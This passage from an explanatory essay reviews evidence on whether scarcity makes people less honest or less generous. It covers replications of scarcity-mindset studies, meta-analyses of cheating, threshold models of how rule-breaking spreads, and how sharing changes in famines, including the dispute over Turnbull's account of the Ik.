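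Tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* and found a simpler explanation. Each level had only seven targets, so later shots had fewer left to hit. Rich players took an average of nearly six shots per level and poor players two or three, so the extra shots lowered the rich players' average per shot. On the first three shots of each level, which both groups could take, poor players did no better. The original experiment was too small to rule out a difference on those shots, but a repeat that Shah and colleagues ran in 2019 was large enough to rule one out.

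The structure of the game also explains why poor players borrowed more often. Players could borrow only once they had used up their shots, which happened to the poor on 45% of levels and to the rich on 2%. When poor players had the choice, they declined to borrow 31% of the time, while the rich never declined.

The behaviour that Shah and colleagues reported is repeatable, but it is not good evidence of tunnelling. Tho Pesch and colleagues add that another central experiment in the 2012 paper has failed to replicate. They accept that other studies show people focusing on what they lack, but they find no good evidence that this focus crowds out other useful information. The moral version of the theory depends on that crowding out.

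A 2013 study by Anandi Mani and colleagues made the claim about mental capacity famous. They found that Indian sugar-cane farmers did worse on tests of reasoning and self-control before the harvest than after it, by about as much as if they had lost a night's sleep. In *Replicating scarcity*, Collins considers an effect of that size too large to believe.

Later studies support a much smaller effect, if there is one at all. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 studies of 30,341 people whose finances changed through a harvest, a payday, a cash gift or something similar. Having more money improved performance by 0.06 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with a plausible range from zero to 0.18. The data were only 1.35 times as likely if money has an effect as if it has none, which is close to no evidence either way. Studies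 of cash gifts gave moderate evidence for an effect, while studies of paydays gave moderate evidence against one. Harvest studies in Zambia and Uganda agreed with the Indian result, but one in Brazil did not. Even where farmers do think less clearly before a harvest, the cause may be the heavy work and lost sleep involved in preparing for it.

Poor people score lower on average than rich people on cognitive tests. In *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, De Almeida, Scott and colleagues pooled mostly correlational studies and estimated the gap at 0.29 to 0.58 standard deviations. Szecsi and colleagues point out that education accounts for about 60% of that gap, and that such comparisons cannot show that being short of money impairs thinking.

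In a third group of studies, researchers ask people to imagine lacking something or to recall a time when they did. The psychologists Leif Nelson and Don Moore had doctoral students rerun 20 scarcity studies, with mixed results. Nelson concludes in The Last Word on Nothing's *An Empirical Audit* that merely thinking about scarcity does not change people's mental abilities much. The students did not rerun any of the original field studies, so their results do not show what real shortages do.

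### The pooled evidence on cheating

Hardship might still make people less honest even if it barely affects their test scores. *Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior* (Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 44 studies of 6,921 people. It separated three kinds of acute scarcity (too little money, hunger or thirst, and reminders of scarcity) from low social class, which it treated as chronic. A positive effect size (g) means that people with less behaved less ethically.

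| Kind of scarcity | Studies | People | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, all studies | 21 | 3,136 | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.54 |
| Financial, without six outliers | 15 | 2,252 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |
| Hunger or thirst | 9 | 686 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.61 |
| Reminders | 3 | 575 | 0.32 | 0.14 to 0.50 |
| Low social class | 11 | 2,524 | 0.02 | −0.14 to 0.18 |

Elbæk and colleagues conclude that acute scarcity makes people more likely to cheat, but chronic scarcity does not. The effects are small to medium, but in a cheating game even a small standardized effect (g) can mean a lot of extra lying, because luck accounts for much of the variation in what people report. For example, if 70% of a group report the winning side of a single coin flip, the estimated cheating rate is 40%. An effect of 0.24 would raise winning reports to about 80% and the estimated cheating rate to about 60%.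 On the same scale, the rise in cheating during the Kenyan crisis is a little under 0.4.

The figure for financial scarcity is the least secure of the positive results. It becomes statistically significant only when the researchers leave out six studies with extreme results, so the published 0.24 is based on fewer people than the headline total includes. Even then, the results vary far more than chance would explain, perhaps because the studies measure different things. Andreoni and colleagues (2017), whose work was among the outliers, posted "misdelivered" envelopes of money to Dutch homes and found that richer households returned more of them. This difference has more to do with chronic hardship than with a sudden loss. Other experiments created scarcity by giving some participants less than others. Birkelund and Cherry (2020) found that participants who received less cheated more and justified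 it by their disadvantage, which may reflect a sense of entitlement more than need.

Journals also tend to prefer positive results. Elbæk and colleagues calculate that, for this preference to account for the overall effect, significant positive findings would have to be about seven times as likely to be published as other findings, and they call their result fairly robust. But only 18 of the 44 studies had a significant positive finding. The other 26, pooled, give an estimate of −0.06. That figure is too low, because it excludes every study that found a clear effect, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on a minority of the studies.

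The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2021, and no journal version seems to have followed. Elbæk and two co-authors still cited it as a preprint in a review three years later. By then, Elbæk had run new experiments to test its conclusion. In *Resource scarcity does not make your cheat*, a profile by the Danish research foundation AUFF, Elbæk describes these experiments as more robust than the earlier studies and reports that acute scarcity did not increase cheating.

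### Cheating for food and cheating for money

Hunger and thirst had the largest pooled effect, but the experiments suggest that they make people more willing to act unethically only when doing so would relieve the need. In five laboratory experiments that Elbæk and colleagues summarise, Yam and colleagues (2014) found that hungry or thirsty people were more willing to behave unethically to relieve their hunger or thirst, but less willing than other people when the gain was unrelated. Williams and colleagues (2016) likewise found that people deprived of food or water cheated more to win a prize, but only if the prize could relieve the deprivation.

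In experiments, hungry people cheated more for food but less for other prizes. A weakened conscience alone would not explain this, because it should make people cheat more for any prize. The economic model explains the extra cheating for food, which is worth more to someone who is hungry, but not the reduced cheating for other prizes. Scarcity theory explains that reduction, because a person absorbed in thoughts of food may hardly notice a prize they cannot eat. This is perhaps the best evidence that hunger affects cheating through attention as well as need, though it comes from a handful of small experiments.

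Hunger's effect on how people treat money is harder to judge, because people can't eat money but can buy food with it. Briers, Pandelaere and colleagues (2006) found that hungry people were less likely to give to charity, and suggested that the desire for money grew out of the desire for food. An experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Don't make major decisions on an empty stomach* points to a weaker link. Hunger made people much more impatient for food, but only about a quarter of that effect carried over to other goods.

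Elbæk, Mitkidis and others tested whether hunger makes people cheat for money. They expected hungry people to cheat more, and expected the effect to depend on childhood circumstances, self-control and how much people valued being moral. Aarhus University's *Can hunger make you cheat?* reports that hunger did not increase cheating. This result contradicts the idea that hunger makes people generally less honest, but it is compatible with the findings of Yam and Williams, since a little extra money cannot relieve hunger until the participant leaves the laboratory.

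Missing a meal seems to have similarly little effect on generosity. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality*, by Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, reports four studies of 795 people. Participants were made hungrier and their blood sugar was lowered, but this had no significant effect on how much they shared or cooperated. In one of the studies, described in University of Bamberg's *Does hunger make you more egoistic?*, students entering or leaving a canteen played a dictator game with either money or small packets of trail mix. Those going in were hungrier but no more selfish, even with the food. This is some evidence against the view that hungry people guard whatever would relieve their hunger, although students who are about to eat lunch give up very little by sharing a snack.

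### When scarcity makes no difference or makes people more honest

In the largest experiments on money and lying, neither a shortage created in the experiment nor a scarcity mindset made people more likely to lie for their own benefit. Lilleholt, Ścigała and Zettler (2023) ran these three online experiments, with 4,193 participants, for *Does resource scarcity increase self-serving dishonesty?* They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Samples of this size would very probably have revealed an effect as large as 0.24.

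The same researchers compared dishonesty across 47 countries, using data from more than 44,000 people, and found that people in poorer countries were no more dishonest than people in richer ones. This is evidence about chronic poverty at most. It may be weak evidence even about that, because participants in cheating experiments are often students, who may not be poor even in a poor country.

When the researchers asked 658 Danish adults, most believed that people in poorer countries were more willing to lie for gain. In the University of Copenhagen's *Are poorer people more dishonest?*, Lilleholt warns that this mistaken belief can keep people poor, because those who hold it may refuse to hire, lend to or do business with them.

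Børsting, Elbæk and colleagues (2024), in *Resource constraints lead to biased attention but decrease unethical behavior*, came closest to testing every step from attention to behaviour. They tracked people's eye movements during a task that let participants cheat to earn more. Those experiencing financial scarcity looked more at the high-paying options, as scarcity theory predicts, but they cheated less than the others, although the researchers had predicted they would cheat more. The researchers suggest that a "moral boundary" may determine when a shift in attention leads to action.

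The experiment is a reason not to infer conduct from attention, because someone can stare at a temptation and still resist it. It is weaker evidence that scarcity makes people more honest. The sample was only 60 people, according to the 2023 preprint. If the researchers split them evenly into two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so a smaller reported difference could easily be a fluke. In a university press release, *People in financial distress behave more morally, says study* (2024), Guy Hochman, one of the researchers, concludes that people do not abandon their moral standards for money even in economic distress. A laboratory experiment with 60 people cannot support such a broad claim, and the Kenyan study contradicts it.

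Large preregistered experiments deserve more weight than an average of many small ones, especially where small studies with positive results were easier to publish. Elsewhere in research on dishonesty, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven large experiments on promises and loyalty, and concludes that effects in this field are probably smaller than psychologists have reported for decades. A brief, mild shortage of money therefore probably does little to people's honesty in general. People may well cheat to relieve hunger or thirst, but nobody seems to have tested this on a comparable scale.

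### What people say about their own morality

Before analysing their survey of 67 countries, Elbæk and colleagues registered a prediction that people lower on the social ladder would attach less importance to morality. In 58 of the countries, these people instead described morality as more central to who they were. They also attached slightly more moral importance to cooperative acts such as helping relatives and returning favours, and being one standard deviation lower on the ladder was associated with hypothetical donations about 8% higher. The researchers suggest that people with little money depend more on others and so have more reason to value cooperation.

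That explanation also gives a reason for caution, because people who depend on their neighbours have more reason to appear moral as well as to be moral. Part of the questionnaire measured how much people wanted to stand out as moral to those around them. Elbæk and colleagues acknowledge that relying on self-reports is a central limitation, but they cite research in which people's stated intentions to donate predicted their real donations.

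Even if words generally predict deeds, hardship may change one without the other. Pacific Standard's *Low Glucose Liberals* describes an experiment in which 104 students fasted for four hours and then had either a sugary or a diet drink. Those who stayed hungry expressed more support for social welfare, but when they had money to divide, they shared no more than the others. Someone who read only their questionnaires would have thought hunger made them more generous.

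Self-reports are more useful for finding out whether people have given up a commitment. If poverty made people stop caring about honesty or fairness, they would probably say these mattered less to them, but the survey found a slight tendency in the other direction. However, it did not measure sudden loss. The researchers collected their data during the pandemic, but they asked people about their place in society rather than what they had lost.

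### Why scarcity could push conduct either way

In *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, Civai, Elbæk and Capraro (2024) propose a two-stage framework to explain the conflicting results. Scarcity first draws attention to whatever is missing and burdens the mind, as in the original theory. What people do next depends on their personal characteristics and surroundings. Lasting features, such as an empathetic personality or a close-knit village, change how strongly scarcity affects conduct. Scarcity can also change temporary features, such as a person's emotions or beliefs about what others will do, which then affect conduct.

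The framework's most useful idea is that people under scarcity tend to do whatever will restore what they lack, whether or not it is selfish. During the first Covid-19 lockdowns, people who mainly missed their freedom were less willing to give up time outside to help shorten the lockdown for everyone, while people who mainly missed company were more willing. Staying indoors took away more of the freedom the first group missed, but a shorter lockdown would let the second group see people again sooner. The idea also fits the thirsty participants who cheated only for a prize that would ease their thirst.

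Civai and colleagues report that in most studies scarcity also increases parochialism, the tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders. People who feel short of money tend to prefer local charities to international ones. Yet the Guatemalan coffee growers favoured their own village less in the lean season than during the harvest, and Thai rice farmers showed a similar pattern. Civai and colleagues suggest that in farming communities where people live in similar ways, they expect favours to be returned, so they benefit in the long run from helping outsiders. Where groups differ more and trust each other less, people under pressure protect what they have.

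This explanation is plausible, but the farmer studies were not designed to test it. The framework includes so many personal and social factors that a researcher could fit it to almost any result afterwards. To test it properly, researchers would have to predict which communities will turn inward when food or money runs short, then check whether they do.

The first stage also relies on the weak evidence for tunnelling and reduced mental capacity. Much of the framework would still hold without these effects, because people might seek what they lack only because they need it more, as the economic model assumes, with no change in how well they think. For example, in the experiments in *When resources run short*, participants under scarcity spent fewer tokens on punishing someone who had divided money unfairly. They may have been too preoccupied with their own resources to care about the injustice,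 or they may have cared just as much but found punishment harder to afford.

### From a missed meal to ruin

A laboratory can create only a mild shortage. Participants skip a meal or start a game with fewer tokens, and they know the shortage will end within hours. *Dealing with Too Little* reports a set of studies in which scarcity did not change how much people snacked. It argues that such shortages are often not threatening enough to alter behaviour, and that a shortage that lasts or endangers a person's wellbeing is more likely to do so.

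If they are right, the null results on cheating are weak evidence about people facing ruin. A student who is a few euros short has no pressing need for the money a lie would bring, so it is easy to be honest. No experiment lasting an afternoon could reproduce a crisis as long and severe as the one in Kenya. Simply scaling up the laboratory effects would also be a mistake, because prolonged starvation changes the body and mind in ways that a missed lunch does not.

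Experiments can still help show how hardship works. The finding that thirsty people cheat for water but not for other prizes would be hard to obtain in a famine, where almost anything can be traded for food. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that dishonest people were more likely to become poor.

Studies of real money partly close the gap in severity. Some involved large sums. Workers in India, for example, made fewer errors of attention after being paid nearly a month's wages at once. But across all such studies the average effect on mental performance was only 0.06. Unless severe losses impair thinking far more than these gains improved it, reduced mental capacity cannot explain much of an increase in cheating as large as Kenya's. Greater need is a likelier cause, and so is seeing how neighbours respond to the same hardship. People can see this in a slump or a famine, but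 in most laboratory experiments a participant who is short of tokens decides alone.

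## How rule-breaking spreads when others are seen to break the rules

When many people start to cheat during an economic slump, their example may lead others to cheat too, including some who have lost nothing.

### Conditional norms

Many people follow a social norm only under certain conditions, which the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri set out in a theory of norms. *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It* (Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger, 2019) applies the theory to lying. In their account, a norm against lying exists when people expect most others around them not to lie, expect most others to disapprove of lying, and prefer not to lie as long as both expectations hold. People with this conditional preference may start lying without any change in their character, simply because they conclude that others are lying too or no longer disapprove.

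It is hard to say whether someone who lies after seeing others lie has abandoned a commitment. They have broken one if they believe lying is wrong whatever others do, but find it easier when others lie too. If they only committed to being honest with honest people, lying to liars does not break that commitment.

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) estimated how common conditional rule-following is. Participants in their online experiments moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The stated rule was to wait for the green light, but nobody enforced it and breaking it hurt no one. Waiting cost people about half of what they could have earned, yet 55–70% waited.

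The researchers then asked 159 people whether they would obey the rule if various shares of other participants did. Twenty per cent said they would obey however few others did, 34% said they would never obey, and 31% said they would obey only if enough others did. The other 15% gave answers with no consistent pattern. The proportions could be quite different for rules against lying or stealing, which people have better reasons to obey than a rule about a light on a screen.

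### The threshold model

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how people with conditional preferences affect one another. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must be doing something before that person joins in.

Suppose ten colleagues could all pad their expenses, but each will do so only after seeing a certain number of the others do it. If those numbers are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, nobody starts, because everyone needs to see at least one other person cheat first.

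Then one of the two people with a threshold of 1 suffers a hardship that lowers their threshold to 0, so they cheat without seeing anyone else do it. The other person with a threshold of 1 sees this and cheats too. Two people are now cheating, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are cheating, although only one of them has suffered any hardship.

When the hardship passes, the first person's threshold returns to 1, but they keep cheating because they can now see nine others doing it. All ten people have the thresholds they started with, yet everyone cheats where nobody did before. An observer who judged their values by their conduct would wrongly conclude that they had abandoned them.

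The economic model of cheating helps explain why hardship would lower a person's threshold. Alfonsi and colleagues assume that lying distresses people less when they think more people are doing it. In the earlier example, the distress of lying lowers a person's utility by 0.35, while the 40 shillings gained raise it by 0.27 at a normal income. If seeing one other person cheat reduced the distress to 0.25, this person would then cheat too, so their threshold would be 1. When their income halves, the same 40 shillings raise utility by 0.49. That outweighs the full distress of 0.35, so they will cheat even if nobody else does.

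In this model, cheating can become widespread in one office and stay rare in another with almost identical staff. If the colleague with a threshold of 2 had needed to see three people cheat instead, the cheating would have stopped at two.

The model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does, although people usually hide their lies. It doesn't include punishment, and in the example only one threshold changes, whereas a real crisis would probably change many at once. It also counts how many people break the rules but not how serious their violations are. In *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, an experiment with 750 people, many participants who saw a minor violation copied it, but a minority committed a worse one. Computer simulations in the same study suggest that even a few such people can move a group from widespread compliance to general rule-breaking.

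### How contagious rule-breaking is

Gächter and colleagues tested whether rule-breaking spreads by showing participants the recorded moves of up to six others. Among participants who saw nobody else, 77% waited for the green light. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more reduced this by about eight percentage points, and when all six broke the rule, 55% still waited. The share of rule-breakers mattered more than their number, which suggests that one rule-breaker has less influence in a larger group.

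These results allow a rough estimate of how far rule-breaking would spread. The highest rate of compliance in any condition was 81%, so compliance fell by about 25 points between the best examples and the worst. At that rate, if a shock made an extra 10% of people break a rule, another 2.5% would follow their example, then about 0.6% would follow those, and the total would settle at just over 13%. In the office, by contrast, every new cheat brought in one more. The first rule-breaker had a stronger effect than the average one, but seeing one person in six (17% of the group) break the rule led only another 8% of observers to break it.

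Contagion this weak makes a crisis somewhat worse but can't sustain cheating after the crisis ends. It also couldn't by itself explain the rise in Kenya, where cheating kept climbing for a year. Contagion may well be stronger among neighbours who watch each other for months than among strangers watching circles on a screen. Some of the effect in the experiment also lasted. When participants later did the task alone, those who had seen only rule-breakers were about 12 percentage points more likely to break the rule than those who had seen none.

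### Punishing rule-breakers when money is short

People also keep rules because others punish those who break them. If hardship makes people less willing to punish, it could lower many people's thresholds for breaking rules at the same time.

*When resources run short* describes 2026 experiments in which Chinese students watched someone divide 100 tokens unfairly with a stranger, and could spend up to 30 tokens of their own to punish that person. Each token they spent took three from the person they were punishing. The 70 students in the first experiment did this twice, once with a basic fee of 3 yuan and once with 15. They spent an average of 7.00 tokens when they were short of money and 8.59 when they were not. The gap was widest for the most unfair divisions. A second experiment, with 41 students, found much the same result on two occasions two months apart.

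This is modest evidence that scarcity reduces punishment. Because every student experienced both fees, some may have guessed what the researchers expected. A comparison using only the fee each student received first showed no statistically significant difference, though it was less likely to detect one. Even if the effect is real, the students still seem to have cared about fairness, since they punished the worst divisions most heavily.

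The Afghan farmers studied by Bartoš cut back on punishment much more in the lean season. They played in groups of three men from the same village. The first had 10 units, worth about $2, and could give some to the second, who had none. The third had 5 units and could spend one to take three from the first, or two to take six. In the lean season, 62% of the men in the third role would punish someone who gave nothing, compared with 94% after the harvest. The smallest gift they would leave unpunished averaged 1.4 units in the lean season and 3.0 after the harvest.

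Farmers in harder-hit villages cut back on punishment more than others, but farmers whose own finances had worsened did not, so a simple shortage of money does not explain the drop well. Bartoš infers that the norm itself had changed, with whole villages expecting less of people in the lean season.

The farmers may have been lenient. Neighbours cannot always tell who is too poor to share, so punishing less protects those who have nothing to give. In effect, the village exempts everyone until the harvest. The political economist Elinor Ostrom described communities that, during shortages, reduced fines for breaking water-sharing rules and went on cooperating. The Afghan farmers likewise gave almost as much in the lean season (2.9 units) as after the harvest (3.1).

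On a less hopeful reading, weaker punishment is the first stage of decay. Bartoš points to laboratory experiments in which people who could not punish each other cooperated less and less over time. The Afghan results count only slightly against this. The men who decided how much to give do not seem to have expected punishment to weaken, since about 70% in each season thought their gift would go unpunished. They also gave about as much in a version of the game without punishment, so they probably did not share out of fear. A norm that depends more on fear might not last when punishment weakens.

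### False beliefs about other people's honesty

A cascade could also start without any hardship. If a colleague with a threshold of 1 wrongly suspected another of padding expenses, they would start padding their own, and everyone else would follow, including the colleague they had suspected.

People tend to think others are less honest than they are. For *Beliefs versus Reality*, Jareef Martuza, Helge Thorbjørnsen and Hallgeir Sjåstad let people lie anonymously for a small gain and asked them what percentage of others would lie. Across 31 comparisons, the guesses were too high by an average of 13.6 percentage points. Human Progress' *People overestimate the actual dishonesty of others* reports an effect size of g = 0.61, a little more than medium, with 63.5% of participants guessing at least five points too high and 25.4% guessing too low.

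*New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* (Dolan, 2026) reports that about 30% of participants cheated, while a group of professional managers expected 55% to cheat. All the participants lived in the United States, but *Stronger Conspiracy Beliefs Are Associated With a Stronger Tendency to Act Dishonestly* (Alper, Toribio-Flórez and colleagues) also found a tendency to overestimate dishonesty in Turkey, Canada and South Africa.

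Overestimation alone evidently does not start a cascade, because most of these people stayed honest while believing that cheating was more common than it was. Hardship could start one this way only if it made people more suspicious than usual, which is plausible. The overestimates were larger when real money was at stake than in imaginary situations, and the researchers suggest that people who feel tempted assume others feel the same. Hardship strengthens temptation, so it might also increase suspicion, but these studies did not follow anyone through a crisis.

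People may sometimes suspect others of cheating because it gives them an excuse to cheat. Bicchieri and colleagues asked people whether most players in an earlier die game had lied. Some knew they would play the game themselves, while others found out only after answering. Those who knew were more likely to say that lying was widespread, and they then lied more. They did not similarly persuade themselves that most people approved of lying, and apparently did not need to, since believing that most people disapproved did not stop participants from lying.

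But excuses can't explain all of the overestimation, because Martuza and colleagues found it among people who had behaved honestly as well as those who had cheated.

### What stops or reverses a cascade

The cascade in the office can also run backwards. Suppose the person who started it decides to stop cheating, whatever the others do. The colleague with a threshold of 9 now sees only eight people cheating and stops. The colleague with a threshold of 8 then sees only seven and stops too, and so on until nobody is cheating. But if the first to reform is the person with a threshold of 5, only the four people with higher thresholds follow, and the other five go on cheating. Reform therefore spreads further when it starts with someone who has a low threshold.

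#### Visible compliance

People who cheat because they overestimate how much others cheat might do so less if they learned the truth. Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, tested this with 240 people who repeatedly rolled dice for money in groups of ten. After each round, some of them saw what the rest of their group had reported. On average, this made little difference. But among people who had overestimated the lying in their group, an estimated 22% lied if they saw the reports, compared with 56% if they did not. Among those who had underestimated it, seeing the reports raised the estimated share who lied from 13% to 26%.

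The size of these effects is uncertain because Rauhut regrouped people by their beliefs in each round, after the information had begun to change those beliefs. The overestimators who received the information may have differed from those who did not. Still, the pattern supports the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's warning that ignorance of other people's offences helps to keep us honest. Publishing the true rate of cheating should help when people overestimate it, but could make matters worse in a crisis where most people really are cheating.

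People also seem to copy good examples less than bad ones. In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022), 842 students decided 20 times whether to give money to a charity or take money from it. Donations were about 20% lower among students who could see each other's choices, because they gave less after seeing others take but no more after seeing others give. An earlier version, *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, traces the decline to changed beliefs about the norm, especially among students who had followed it at first.

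Donations held steady when students also learned whether others in their group had correctly answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team. The students then copied good examples as well as bad ones, perhaps because they felt they had something in common. This simple remedy may not work elsewhere, because a later experiment with 7,033 people, *Group identity and peer effects in rule‐following*, found that rule-breaking spread whether or not the rule-breaker belonged to the observer's own group.

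People are also persuaded more by what others do than by what others say they approve of. In a follow-up to their die game, Bicchieri and colleagues found that people told that most players had been honest inferred that most disapproved of lying, but people told that most players disapproved of lying were less ready to infer that most had been honest. A campaign that only reports disapproval, like the reminder given to the Thai rice farmers, may leave people believing that everyone cheats anyway.

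#### Enforcement and institutions

Punishment works if people think it is likely. In a version of the traffic-light task where jumping the light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, 61% of participants obeyed the rule. When Gächter and colleagues added a 10% chance that rule-breakers would lose all their earnings, 62% obeyed. When the chance was 90%, 78% obeyed.

A brief crackdown can reverse the cheating that a brief hardship set off, provided that the hardship is over. If the office checked every expense claim for a month, all ten colleagues would stop cheating. When the checks ended, they would stay honest, because each would cheat only after seeing someone else do it. But if one person were still desperate enough to cheat first, cheating would spread again.

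If ordinary people punish less when they are poor, enforcement falls to institutions such as courts and employers. These are effective only if people have some trust that the checks are real, that others face them too, and that any published figures are true. There is less direct evidence on the role of trust than on punishment, but institutions can affect whether news of wrongdoing leads to more of it. Rauhut notes that the exposure of child abuse by Catholic priests led to heavier sanctions and strengthened the norm against such abuse.

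Institutions can also keep rule-breaking from spreading by relieving hardship before anyone is desperate enough to start it. Bartoš cites evidence that a large public employment programme reduced the risk of communal conflict. Norms that break down can also recover, as sharing did among the Ik of Uganda after a famine.

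## How sharing shrinks as a famine deepens

When a community runs short of food, people often share more at first. If the shortage continues, they start keeping food for close relatives, and in the worst famines even parents and children may stop feeding one another. The anthropologist Robert Dirks described this sequence in *Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (1980), after surveying historical and ethnographic accounts of hunger in many societies.

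### Alarm, resistance and exhaustion

Dirks called the three stages alarm, resistance and exhaustion, after Hans Selye's account of how the body reacts to prolonged stress. Thomas, Paine and Brenton later combined these stages with another review's findings and renamed alarm "exploration" and resistance "retrenchment".

In the alarm stage, people become more active. Families work harder, send members away to earn money and revive contact with distant relatives and allies. They also help each other more than in normal times. Most riots and rebellions happen at this stage, while people still have the strength for them. Dirks warned that an ordinary lean season can look much like the alarm stage, which may help explain why the Guatemalan coffee growers did more for strangers before the harvest than during it.

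By the resistance stage, people have less to spare and less energy to look for more. They hide their stores and tell neighbours that they have run out. They call in debts, which causes resentment, and share only with their household or close relatives. The poor, the chronically ill and the elderly lose the help they used to get. Theft and violence increase. However, violence fell during hard years in nineteenth-century Bavaria and France, perhaps because those shortages were less severe.

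In the exhaustion stage, even families stop cooperating. People hoard food rather than share it with their own household, and some abandon their children or elderly parents. Young people may form gangs to forage or steal. Leaders lose influence because they have nothing left to distribute. But Thomas and colleagues report that some sharing often survives even in the most extreme conditions.

### Why sharing breaks down

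Many societies insure themselves against bad luck by sharing, an arrangement known as risk pooling. Among the Maasai of East Africa, a herder who loses cattle to drought or disease can ask a partner for animals. The partner gives them without expecting repayment, but can ask for help after a loss of their own. In *Does Scarcity Lead to Selfishness?*, an article for Anthropology News (2021), the anthropologists Cathryn Townsend, Athena Aktipis and Lee Cronk point out that such systems work when losses strike people at different times and places, but tend to collapse when everyone is in need at once.

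Suppose ten households each need ten sacks of grain to last until the harvest. In one year, two have nothing and the other eight have 13 sacks each. The village has 104 sacks, so everyone can eat if the eight give away part of their surplus. In another year, drought leaves every household with six sacks. The village now has 60, enough for only six households, so sharing cannot feed everyone. A household that gives away a sack brings itself closer to starvation, and the recipients may not live to return the favour.

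Sharing requires a greater sacrifice in the second year of a famine, just as honesty does for people who lose their income. A collapse in sharing therefore does not by itself show that people value generosity less.

Famines rarely leave everyone equally short. In northern Nigeria, the geographer Michael Watts found that poor Hausa farmers sold livestock, pledged their farms and borrowed grain at ruinous interest, while richer farmers lent them the grain and bought their animals and land cheaply. Some of those who stop sharing in a famine like this still have plenty and are profiting from other people's hunger, so hunger cannot explain or excuse their conduct.

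### How well the stages fit different famines

The evidence for the stages is mainly descriptions by anthropologists, historians and travellers. Few of them measured how much people shared, and reviewers have had to combine accounts from different points in different famines, so it is hard to know how often a single community passes through all three stages in order. Thomas and colleagues present their version as a guide for further research and call for studies that follow communities before, during and after a shortage.

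Dirks nevertheless found very similar patterns in societies that had little else in common. Studies of farming households in Nigeria and India describe families who first rely on relatives and wild foods, then sell what they own, and finally leave. The anthropologist Larissa Lomnitz observed part of this sequence among migrant families in a Mexico City shanty town, who cooperated during moderate shortages but looked after themselves in severe ones.

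These similarities are not enough to predict exactly what a particular community will do. Thomas and colleagues warn that groups enter a famine from different starting points and with different expectations of one another. In nineteenth-century Hausaland, villagers could turn to richer neighbours for gifts and to state granaries filled by a grain tax. Many of these protections had weakened or disappeared by the 1970s, so people facing an equally severe drought would have had fewer ways to help each other.

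Famines also develop unevenly. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Trajectories into Famine*, conditions in Pibor County, South Sudan, in 2020 worsened, partly recovered or levelled off, and then worsened again. People in such a famine might move back and forth between generosity and hoarding, so the stages are best understood as common responses to increasing deprivation that need not follow a set order or schedule.

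The evidence for the exhaustion stage has another weakness. Thomas and colleagues base their claims about youth gangs and hoarding within households partly on *The Mountain People* (1972), Colin Turnbull's book about the Ik of northern Uganda, which is one of the most disputed works in anthropology.

### The Ik

Turnbull, a British anthropologist, had become famous for an affectionate book about the Mbuti of the Congo. Between 1964 and 1967 he did fieldwork among the Ik, a few thousand people living in the mountains near Uganda's borders with Kenya and Sudan. The government had already turned much of their hunting land into a wildlife reserve, and drought struck while he was there.

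Turnbull described the Ik as people who had stopped caring for one another. They took food from the mouths of the old, left children to fend for themselves from about the age of three, and laughed when a child fell into the fire. Some hid the deaths of relatives to avoid paying for a funeral. One couple shut their starving daughter in their house until she died. Turnbull called the Ik "the loveless people" and concluded that constant scarcity had given them a culture of selfishness. He proposed that soldiers round them up and scatter them around Uganda in groups of about ten, so that the culture would die out.

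Turnbull also generalized from the Ik to everyone else, calling morality "yet another luxury" that people can and should discard in times of stress (quoted by Kwame Anthony Appiah in *The New York Review of Books*, 2000). His book became a best-seller, and Peter Brook turned it into a play. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins cited the selfishness of the Ik as an example of how much cultures can differ.

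#### Criticisms of Turnbull

The linguist Bernd Heine visited the Ik in 1983 and found people so unlike those in Turnbull's book that he sometimes felt he was studying a different group. In a 1985 article, also titled *The Mountain People*, Heine reports that Pirre, where Turnbull did most of his research, had at times contained more outsiders than Ik. Some of the people who told Turnbull about Ik customs were Diding'a, a neighbouring group. Turnbull had also treated the Ik as hunter-gatherers who had only recently lost their way of life, although there was evidence that they had always farmed. Heine concluded that Turnbull had projected his own feelings onto them.

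The book itself gives readers reason for doubt. Appiah notes that Turnbull dismisses every kind person as untypical and puts the worst interpretation on whatever the others do. Turnbull also describes thoughts that nobody could have told him. For instance, he says that the dead girl's parents covered her body with stones only to stop scavengers from scattering her remains over a neighbour's field.

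These criticisms weaken Turnbull's claims about Ik culture more than his evidence about famine. Even if some of the people at Pirre were not Ik, their conduct could still show how hunger affects people, though it could not show what the Ik were like. Heine arrived long after the famine, so he could not check what Turnbull said he had seen during it.

Some of the best evidence against Turnbull's conclusion comes from his own book. When Nangoli's husband died, she grieved openly, tore down their house and left. Turnbull later found her and her relatives across the border in Sudan, where they had built a village beside a stream and were hunting successfully. They welcomed their visitors, shared meat and berries with them, and sat talking around the fire. These people were also Ik and had recently lived near Pirre, but they now had enough to eat.

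This is close to a natural comparison between hungry and well-fed members of the same society, but an imperfect one, because the people who left may already have been closer to each other. We also have only Turnbull's account of the village, although he had little reason to invent one that contradicted his argument.

#### The Ik fifty years later

Townsend spent all of 2016 with the Ik and returned in each of the next two years. She found people who routinely shared food, water, clothing and money. A hungry person who came across a neighbour eating could take some of the meal. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and many believe that earth spirits punish those who don't. They told Townsend that they share more in the dry "hunger season". One man explained that a family who kept all their grain would still run out, and then nobody would help them. The Ik had also taken in a widow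 and her baby from the Turkana, a people who often raid them.

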